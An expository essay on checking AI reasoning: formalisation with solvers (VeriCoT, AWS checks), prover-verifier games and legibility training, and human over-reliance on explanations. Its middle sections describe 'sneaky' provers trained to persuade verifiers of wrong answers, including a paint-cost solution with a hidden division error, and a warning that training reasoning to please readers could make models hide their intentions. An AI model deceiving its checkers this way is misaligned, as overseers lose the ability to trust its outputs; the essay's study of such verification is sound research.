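We can prove by induction that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. The formula holds for n = 1. If it holds for some n, then adding n + 1 to both sides gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for the next number, so it holds for every positive whole number. Every step is easy to check, but the proof doesn't seem to explain where the formula comes from. Alternatively, we can write the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row and the same numbers backwards underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so twice the sum is 100 × 101 and the sum is 5,050.

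In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof shows how the result depends on some characteristic property, so we can see what would happen if the property were different. The second proof does this. If we use the first 100 odd numbers instead, each column adds up to 200, and the sum must be 10,000. Lean's kernel would accept either proof, so its acceptance doesn't show whether a proof explains anything.

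Whether a proof conveys an idea may depend on the reader as well as the proof. An expert can see the idea in a page of algebra that a student can only check line by line, and a reader with a far better memory might see one in 17 million lines of Lean. Sernau's version of the proof is less than a hundredth as long as the original, which means that much of what made the original unreadable was padding.

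A person can also understand a proof without being sure that it is correct. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, was not entirely sure of one of his own proofs and supported a project to check it in Lean. He understood the ideas well but still wanted the proof checked. The AI proofs have made this caution more common. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster released three results from his work on fluid equations in September and held back another because Lean had not finished verifying it.

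In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a social process, rather than formal proof, convinces mathematicians. Colleagues read a proof, simplify it and use it in their own work until they trust the theorem. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes their remark that for almost all theorems, no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will". Its case studies suggest that authors can now often produce one with a manageable amount of work, and AI has since made the prediction look badly wrong. But their description of how mathematicians come to trust a theorem still fits. Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz have been simplifying the Riemann proof in this way, although they began after the checkers had established that it was correct.

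How much a user loses by having only assurance that a result is true depends on what she wants to do with it. If she needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in her own argument, she can use it without knowing why it is true, as mathematicians do with theorems whose proofs they have never read. But she has to understand the proof if she wants to adapt its method to another problem, or to know whether a faster algorithm matters in practice.

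A lender could certify what its network decided about the refused applicant, but somebody would have to define precisely what makes a refusal right before the lender could certify that this one was. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't face this problem, because mathematicians have already stated the hypothesis precisely.

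## Turning reasons in ordinary language into checkable logic

People usually receive explanations in prose, which a solver can't process. Researchers try to solve this by translating ordinary sentences into formulas, which is called formalisation. A language model translates the sentences, and a solver then checks whether each step follows from the ones before. When a step doesn't follow, the program looks for a premise the writer left out and a source that supports it.

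### A ruling with a hidden premise

Suppose a lender's policy says that borrowers may pause their payments only if they have lost their job. Maya asks whether she can pause hers, and the lender's chatbot answers: "Your contract with your employer ended in March, so you have lost your job. Borrowers may pause their payments only if they have lost their job. You may therefore pause your payments."

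With an arrow for "if … then", the answer looks like this:

| Sentence | Formula | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Her contract ended | ended | Maya told the lender |
| She has lost her job | lost job | Follows only with an extra premise |
| Borrowers may pause only if they have lost their job | may pause → lost job | The lender's policy |
| She may pause her payments | may pause | None |

The extra premise is "ended → lost job". It may not hold, because Maya may have started another job the next day, or the lender may count only dismissals. Once the premise is written down, she can ask whether the lender accepts it.

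The last step doesn't follow even with that premise. The policy makes losing a job necessary for a pause but not sufficient, since the lender may also require a clean record. A solver would show this by finding a case in which every premise is true but Maya isn't allowed to pause.

Now suppose the translator mistranslates "only if" as "if" and writes "lost job → may pause". The last step now follows, so the solver marks the whole ruling as valid. Maya stops paying, and the lender records a missed payment. The solver worked correctly, because the conclusion follows from the formulas it received.

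### How VeriCoT works through a chain of thought

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a program that checks a chain of thought in this way. It takes each step in turn:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, adding new terms if the existing ones aren't enough. If it keeps failing, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
2. The solver checks whether the established facts rule the formula out. If they do, the step is a contradiction.
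3. If the formula follows from the established facts, it joins them.
4. Otherwise the model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the established facts, and the solver tries again with the rest. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT marks it as ungrounded.

A failed step doesn't end the check, but the chain passes only if every step follows.

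In Feng and colleagues' main example, a document says that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The model then states that a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the document's rule, which covers children under 21, and so does the conclusion that Charlie qualifies.

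Real chains of reasoning failed in each of the three ways. In a logic puzzle about animals, the model reached the right answer but added that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating. VeriCoT marked this claim as ungrounded. The claim was also false, because the rabbit eats the dog in the puzzle, but VeriCoT had not turned that fact into a premise, so it could not find the contradiction.

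One biomedical chain of reasoning included the claim that certain channels in cell membranes could deliver large drug molecules. An earlier step had stated that the channels admit only molecules up to 1,000 daltons, and VeriCoT added the premise that the drugs are heavier, which exposed the contradiction. In a tax case, the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications" could not be expressed in the solver's language, but the model could leave it out.

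Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 logic puzzles from a collection called ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the translating. The last column of this table follows from their other figures:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
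| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

They call a pass a strong predictor of a right answer. This holds for the puzzles, whose rules are already close to logic. For the other two sets, only about 86 and 56 chains passed, so the gaps in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for extra premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3, 2.9 and 0.6 per cent, so nearly every chain relied on premises it didn't state. When they instead showed the model its errors and let it revise, the pass rates rose to 60.1, 33.4 and 25.2 per cent. The revisions made the reasoning easier to check, but accuracy changed by less than two points on each set, and a revised chain may not describe how the model reached its answer.

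### Supplying a premise and finding its source

The program can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is true, then so is the conclusion". The solver will accept the resulting argument, so the user needs another way to judge the premises the program adds.

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, study arguments with unstated parts. For example, a forecast of rain supports taking an umbrella only if we add that people should take umbrellas when rain is forecast. In their system, a language model proposes up to three linking statements, other programs translate everything into formulas, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows.

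Ordinary wording varies, so the system treats two phrases as the same if their similarity score is high enough. Given that a tiger is walking, for example, it can infer that the tiger is moving. But the score is the same in both directions, so the system would probably also infer that a moving tiger is walking. Its intermediate notation also ignores tense and doesn't distinguish singular from plural. Both distinctions would matter to a lender, since a borrower who missed one payment last year differs from one who is missing payments now.

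VeriCoT can use a language model to judge the premises it adds. The judge found support in the source for 87 to 96 per cent of the premises attributed to it, and accepted 84 to 93 per cent of the common-sense ones. These figures probably overstate how many premises are sound, because a model that invents a plausible premise may also approve it.

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checks premises before the solver may use them. A model reads the source and proposes facts and rules, and a separate check looks for support in the text. The design also limits which facts the model may propose. In Maya's case, the model could report that she had lost her job, but it could not enter "may pause" as a fact, because that conclusion had to come from a rule. The model reads the source twice, and the system gives no answer if the two readings lead to different results.

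Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the solver. On 240 legal questions that need two to four steps, the best method without a solver got 87.9 per cent right. Adding a solver raised this to 98.8 per cent. The full set of controls, which mainly determines which answers are withheld, gave 97.1 per cent, counting unanswered questions as errors.

To measure this, Li and colleagues took questions about whether a contract supports a given statement, and had a model recheck the facts behind answers on which both readings agreed. With a DeepSeek model, rechecking withheld 63 of 252 wrong answers and 51 right ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Someone about to sign a contract might accept losing 51 right answers to stop 63 wrong ones.

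Rechecking is weakest when the checker misreads the text in the same way as the first reader. If both misread "only if", the system would admit the false rule about payment breaks and cite the sentence that the rule misrepresents. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and limit their guarantee to what follows from the premises the system has admitted.

### Bad translations and bad arguments

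A clumsy translation can also make good reasoning fail the check. A user who sees only the failure can't tell whether the argument or the translation is at fault.

In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors by translating every chain of thought into logic twice. One translation stays close to the text. The other first restates each step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions. If the two versions differ greatly, or if an apparent failure disappears when the program rewrites the formula in a way the text allows, SymDiag classifies the problem as a translation error. Otherwise it classifies it as a reasoning error and tries to produce a counterexample.

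Cui and colleagues hand-checked 240 chains drawn from mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. SymDiag scored 70.7 at telling sound chains from defective ones, on a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms. It did better than a language model acting as judge but still made many errors. Removing the comparison of translations lowered the score substantially.

They also report that repeated auditing cut translation errors from 20.1 per cent to nearly zero, but these errors were invalid code in Prolog, the programming language that SymDiag uses. "Lost job → may pause" is valid Prolog, so it would not count as one of these errors. Prolog's rules all have the form "this is true if that is true", which makes it easy to misread "only if" as "if". A chain can also pass if every step holds in just one of the two translations, so a lenient misreading may be enough for it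 to pass.

### Amazon's commercial checker

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has sold a checker of this kind since 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of them AWS employees, explains how it works. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into logical rules that the customer's experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot later answers a question about the policy, three models each translate the question and answer into logic. A solver compares the translations, and by default the service reports an ambiguity unless all three agree. It then tests the answer against the rules.

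In one example, a park charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Senior visitors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10 per cent tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. At the ordinary senior rate she would pay $35.75. But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. Using them reduces her discount to 25 per cent, yet buying 15 brings her total to $35.34. The checker reported that the chatbot's answer didn't follow, and gave one case where she gets in and one where she doesn't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the wrong answer.

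The only performance figures come from AWS itself. An and colleagues tested the checker on 1,131 valid statements and 558 others:

| Method | Valid statements approved | Others approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

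An and colleagues describe the three-translation version as more than 99 per cent sound. They count its ten wrong approvals as a share of all 1,689 decisions instead of requiring that there be none, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. The last column is the relevant one for a user who has just seen an approval, and the version's advantage there over a language model alone is small enough to be chance. The language model also approved more than three times as many valid statements.

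AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". In the research paper, the three-translation version classified 42.4 per cent of statements correctly. Most of its errors were valid statements that it did not approve.

AWS's documentation for the product, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, is more cautious. It warns that a verdict of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables can express. The service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The software links each rule to its source sentences so that a reviewer can compare them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that AWS now also applies automated reasoning to what AI agents do.

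### Does the trust only move?

A sceptic could say that all this helps Maya very little. The solver guarantees only that the formulas follow from one another. She can't read formulas, so instead of trusting the chatbot she has to trust the translator, which is usually another language model.

The claim about the solver is correct, and Feng and colleagues make the same point about VeriCoT. *Position* (2026), which supports combining neural networks with solvers, replies that the solver is still the gatekeeper when a model does the translating. That doesn't help Maya, whose bad ruling got past a solver that worked perfectly. But the guarantee is still useful, because models often make mistakes in the deduction itself, as the park example and Li and colleagues' legal questions show, and a solver removes those mistakes.

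Maya can check some of the translation without reading formulas, so she doesn't have to trust all of it. AWS's software can turn each rule back into English. The false rule would come out as "if a borrower has lost their job, they may pause their payments", which she could compare with the policy. The software uses fixed templates because a language model might produce the sentence the rule should have expressed. An earlier tool, *nl2spec* (2023), matches parts of a formula with the words they came from, so a reader can compare them piece by piece.

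Translating the logic back into ordinary language works only if the reader notices the difference between "if" and "only if", and even specialists make mistakes. Feng and colleagues write that if the model had claimed Charlie was at most 15, VeriCoT would have found a contradiction. Under their own formulas, VeriCoT would have found the claim ungrounded rather than contradictory, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15.

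Maya could also test the rules on a case whose answer she knows. If the lender has told her that borrowers with three missed payments can't get a pause, she could ask about someone who has lost a job and missed three payments. A wrong answer would expose the false rule without her having to read it. AWS's customers can run such tests, and the solver can generate more cases for them to judge.

Having several models translate independently requires less of Maya. In An and colleagues' test, requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of 27 wrong approvals, but also removed 148 of 317 right ones. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) also makes use of disagreement. It treats persistent disagreement between translations as a sign that the original sentence is ambiguous, and uses the solver to find a case where the readings differ so that the writer can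 clarify the text.

Agreement is much weaker evidence if the translators tend to make the same mistake. Li and colleagues show that extra votes then make the system more likely to accept a wrong answer. With two of the five models they tried, repeated translations often shared errors, and the whole system did 7.9 percentage points worse than the same model without a solver.

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, found that choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe rule for 5 of 20 statements about cloud security. Their own method gave no unsafe rules in this small sample, but at least three in a larger test. The method uses a solver to order the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest. Starting from a rule strict enough to be safe, a language model looks only at the extra cases that the next looser rule would allow, and judges whether the original sentence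 allows them too. If the model wrongly excludes those cases, the rule stays stricter than necessary, and a violation can get through only if the model wrongly allows them.

Experts can also fix the vocabulary in advance. A lender's lawyers could define "lost job" once, including whether an expired contract counts, and write the rule about payment breaks themselves. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* reports that a controlled vocabulary makes formalisation far more reliable. However, the lawyers would have to foresee the exceptions, because anything without a term in the vocabulary, like the fake doctor's note, goes unchecked. The paper also separates checking a decision from checking its explanation, since an official may reach the right decision and explain it badly.

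Maya still has to trust the translation into logic, but that trust can be better founded. If a model translates each argument from scratch, she replaces one unchecked judgment with another. If the lender's experts have written and tested the rules, many borrowers rely on the same short list, and a regulator or consumer group can examine it for all of them. A model would still have to translate what Maya says about herself, but she knows those facts better than anyone and could correct any sentence that misstated them.

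## Training models to give answers a weaker checker can verify

If an answer has not been translated into logic, a reader has to check it, and a reader who knows less than the model may miss its mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried to train models for legibility, which is how reliably a weaker reader or model can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones by reading them.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

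The idea comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced in 1985. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which a reader can't question. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may be lying. The verifier often asks random questions that the prover can't predict, as the colour-blind man did when he secretly chose whether to swap the two balls.

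A weak verifier can check much more if it can ask the prover questions. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems probably have no short written certificates.

Mathematicians design these protocols by hand. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether two neural networks could learn one by playing against each other. The prover argues that the answer to a question is "yes", whatever the truth, and the verifier tries to give the right answer. Training reduces these two losses:

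verifier's loss = −log(probability it gives to the true answer)

prover's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes")

The prover's and verifier's losses fall together if the true answer is "yes", but if it is "no", the prover can reduce its loss only by misleading the verifier.

Anil and colleagues prove that the game works when the verifier commits to a strategy first, without seeing the question, and the prover then responds as well as it can. The verifier is then complete and sound at every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own. The order matters because if the prover chose its strategy first, the verifier could adapt to whatever the messages revealed, so the prover would do best to send messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier saw the question before choosing its strategy, it could always give that question's answer and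 would learn nothing about checking.

They tested the idea on small pictures made of red and blue squares. Each picture contained one plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier could look at only part of a picture. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When the plus was the wrong colour, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

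Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. Another verifier, trained only with a prover that always told the truth, accepted every false claim.

### Models that prove their own answers

A learned verifier may have weaknesses that no test has found. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a verifier that people write by hand and prove sound. In the paper's example, Bob asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests, but he can't tell from that average whether this answer is right.

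A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince the verifier that it is correct. Two numbers describe how well this works:

- β is the chance that the model convinces the verifier when the question comes at random from a given source.
- s is the highest chance that any prover could convince the verifier of any wrong answer to any question.

The first number, β, is an average over questions, like a test score. The second, s, holds for each question separately, so Bob can run the verifier on his own answer, and if 42 is wrong, the verifier will accept it with probability at most s. The model must also be right at least β − s of the time, because the verifier accepts its answers at least β of the time and accepts wrong ones at most s of the time.

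In their experiment, a small language model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair of multipliers 1 and −1:

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53

The verifier confirms this sum and checks that 53 divides both numbers. These checks are enough because any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so it cannot be larger than 53. No multipliers could make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so s is 0 here.

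| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Copying accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice against the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Copying proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, the model answered almost every question correctly but could prove only three-fifths of its answers. Showing it the intermediate steps largely fixed this but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The practice run took over a month, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

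Each task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. Amit and colleagues point out that developers have since widely adopted their practice method under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito write in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) that this training mostly rewards a correct final answer. A model can get better at producing correct answers without its reasoning becoming easier to check.

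### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning harder to check. At OpenAI, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the original model's work reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's work, especially on problems it often got wrong. Zhu and colleagues later found little change in legibility on similar problems, but they studied a different model and relied mostly on models to rate the solutions.

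Kirchner and colleagues then added a verifier, a language model built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. They trained the two in rounds. First, the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an even mixture of both. Then the prover wrote solutions in a role chosen at random. In the helpful role it had to reach the right answer convincingly, and in the sneaky role it had to reach a wrong one convincingly. For a solution that the verifier scored above the average for that problem and role, the reward was the margin above the average, with this sign:

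| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Plus | Minus |
| Sneaky | Minus | Plus |

All other solutions earned −1. Each round started again from the original models, but the verifier's examples now included the latest attempts to fool it.

In an idealised version of this game, the verifier commits first and the provers respond perfectly. This version is provably at equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound and the helpful prover is always right. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier would be making an avoidable mistake.

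The theorem assumes that a prover can produce any solution to any problem, and that each problem has one known answer. A solution that fits the prover's role must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones must get higher rewards. The proof also assumes that some available verifier judges every solution perfectly, which is doubtful when the verifier is a deliberately small model.

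The actual training broke one of these conditions, because an unconvincing solution earned −1 even if it fitted its role. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward closer to the theory, but it worked worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. As the rounds progressed, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. They were still less often correct than those of the model trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies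 as about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained for correctness alone.

The contractors' results are good evidence that training against a small model can also help people check solutions. But they cover only one kind of easy problem, and Kirchner and colleagues left out about a third of the problems in each round because the prover's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. They also note that a solution can be legible without showing how the prover reasoned. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, for example, was legible but didn't show how it reached the answer.

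### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for a reader might avoid the tax. Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. They first trained one copy, the solver, only for correct answers. A second copy, the translator, then learned to rewrite the solver's work for a smaller verifier with 1.5 billion weights. In its "faithful" role the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its "sneaky" role it was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

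Their theorem has the same form as the earlier one. The game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. The solver no longer has to be correct, because a sound verifier would reject its mistakes however well the translator presented them. The theorem still depends on ideal players and a perfect verifier.

On 1,024 test problems, Kim and Lee report these accuracies:

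| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3% |

The translator therefore barely reduced accuracy, but the table can't establish that its versions were easier to check, because a translator that copied the solver word for word would also have scored 57.0 per cent. The evidence for better legibility is that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not run any tests with people.

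The single prover may also be an unfairly weak comparison. It lost about 60 per cent of the solver's accuracy, whereas the prover in the original experiment lost about a quarter. Kim and Lee built this version themselves and acknowledge that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss. Both models were small and old by 2026 standards, and the problems were again grade-school mathematics.

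In this experiment, "faithful" means only that the translator kept the solver's final answer, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. It could still have discarded all of the solver's working and written a different derivation. That is good enough for checking a word problem, but not for telling the applicant whether her postcode affected the decision.

One advantage of using a translator, for people who monitor models, is that it leaves the solver's own chain of thought unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to please a reader could encourage a model to hide its intentions. Their warning fits the evidence Barez and colleagues describe about rewarding harmless-looking reasoning.

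### Harder problems

Roytburg and colleagues looked for a similar conflict between accuracy and legibility in 12 open reasoning models, using competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They gave part of a model's reasoning to a much weaker model, asked it to finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. If the weaker model often succeeded, they counted the reasoning as useful to it.

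More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked eleventh for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a strong model's reasoning can still be clear to weaker ones. The experiment used only problems that the strong models had solved, so the usefulness score doesn't directly measure whether a reader would catch an error. In a separate test, the score helped predict how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it was less predictive when the reasoning depended on facts.

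*Trust but Verify* (2026) used existing models without training them for legibility. GPT-5.5 defended its answers to 513 very hard questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam while Gemini 3.1 Pro challenged them. Of the answers that survived without revision, 59.0 per cent were right, against 31.0 per cent of the rest. The gap was wider in mathematics (76.7 against 27.6 per cent) and reversed in engineering, which had only 25 questions. This suggests that questioning can help to sort good answers from bad on hard problems, but Gemini is one of the strongest models, so the result is little evidence of how well a weak checker would do.

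A person who questions a model will also make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, add these mistakes to the theory. Suppose each check exposes a false claim 30 per cent of the time, and the person wrongly fails a true claim 2 per cent of the time. If one failed check is enough to reject a claim and the checks are independent, the results are:

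| Checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 67% |

More checks protect a checker from false claims but also lead her to reject more true ones. Small checks can still be better than one large check, because comparing two entries in a timetable is much easier than following a long proof in one go. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, many small checks can meet a chosen error limit when their theory can't guarantee that one large check will, even with the same total effort. The checks must have at least a set chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. Choosing checks at random can guarantee this for a timetable with a fixed list of requirements, but an essay on economic policy has no such list. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues used only models, so they don't show how often people make mistakes.

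None of these experiments trains a model for legibility on hard problems and then tests it with people. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the two roles to searching for evidence. It describes a hypothetical sneaky searcher that finds evidence sufficient to answer a question but so awkward that the answering model wrongly declines to use it. The training has no second searcher and instead adds noise to the evidence to imitate one.

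### Known answers, small verifiers and subtle mistakes

This training requires the developer to know which answers are right, because it rewards the helpful prover for being right and the sneaky one for being wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write legible solutions to problems whose answers aren't known, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

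A lender could more easily train a model to explain whether an applicant meets its published criteria than to predict whether the applicant will repay, since the first question has a definite answer. The lender could check predictions against what past borrowers did, but two borrowers with identical files can turn out differently, so no verifier that sees only the files could accept every right prediction and reject every wrong one.

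Small verifiers may also be poor substitutes for people. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training went similarly when the verifier had anywhere from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these. One prover trained this way was asked the age of a girl's father. It wrote at length about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues admit that poorly chosen settings might explain both failures.

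A person would notice at once that 385 dollars is not an age, but might miss a wrong multiplication that a small model would catch. So success with a small verifier has to be tested with people for each new kind of problem. Even a verifier that does well on familiar solutions may fail on unfamiliar ones. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which the verifier must accept no false reasoning on most problems but may reject some correct reasoning. Its guarantee assumes a finite set of allowed reasoning steps, which suits formal logic much better than ordinary prose.

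The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. In an early round, one of its solutions rambled about what lemonade is and why people sell it. In a later round, it was given a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, where a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. Its solution was clear and orderly, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons needed from three to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

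In a pilot study, contractors caught fewer sneaky solutions from later rounds. But only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue might explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, where they present the decline as a finding.

The method needs the sneaky prover's mistakes to become somewhat subtler, because the verifier can't learn to catch subtle mistakes without seeing them. But the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions, so a company that released the helpful one would be releasing a model that had also practiced deceiving readers. It could instead train the two roles as separate networks and keep the sneaky one for testing verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues did train some separate sneaky provers, but only to attack verifiers that were already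 trained.

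## What people do with explanations they can and cannot check

People often accept a machine's wrong answer when they could have caught the mistake. Researchers call this over-reliance. Many hoped explanations would reduce it and lead to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, found that people with AI help outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did an average of 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An earlier version from 2024 put this gap at 0.23, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that this figure came mostly from experiments with simple classifiers,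 before today's language models. The results also vary so much between experiments that an average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. This would explain why some explanations help and others don't.

### An explanation as a way of checking

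Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a solution and draws the path. Following the path is much quicker than searching the maze. If the path crosses a wall, the user ignores it and solves the maze herself. She can't conclude that the maze has no solution, since there may be another path.

Even a poor system can help in this way. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, Blake classifies 50 per cent of images correctly on his own and the AI gets only 10 per cent right, but its explanations let him recognise every correct answer. He accepts those and does the rest himself:

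0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55

Without a way to tell the good answers from the bad, he would do best to ignore the AI and would stay at 50 per cent.

The same form of explanation can let a reader check a system's answer in one task but not in another. If a system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlighted text alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, she can't do this, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

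### What the earlier studies support

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, there was no complementary performance, meaning that people working with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three, they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The remaining five were clear successes. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in all five and in none of the other 24.

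That looks like a perfect fit, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which studies allowed verification, after the results were known. Two of the studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts. One gave people fixed written arguments and failed, and the other let them converse with the AI and succeeded. Fok and Weld classify only the second as allowing verification. This is reasonable, since someone in a conversation can ask where the text supports a claim, but a sceptic could suspect that the outcome influenced the classification.

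Sorting their entries by the kind of explanation produces almost as neat a pattern:

| Explanation | Clear success | Unclear | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of input features | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Written argument | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Image heat maps or similar images | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Path through a maze | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The results in the table could also mean that arguments in words work better than importance scores, or that question answering suits teamwork better than prediction does. A fairer test would have independent judges rate how checkable each explanation is before anyone sees the results.

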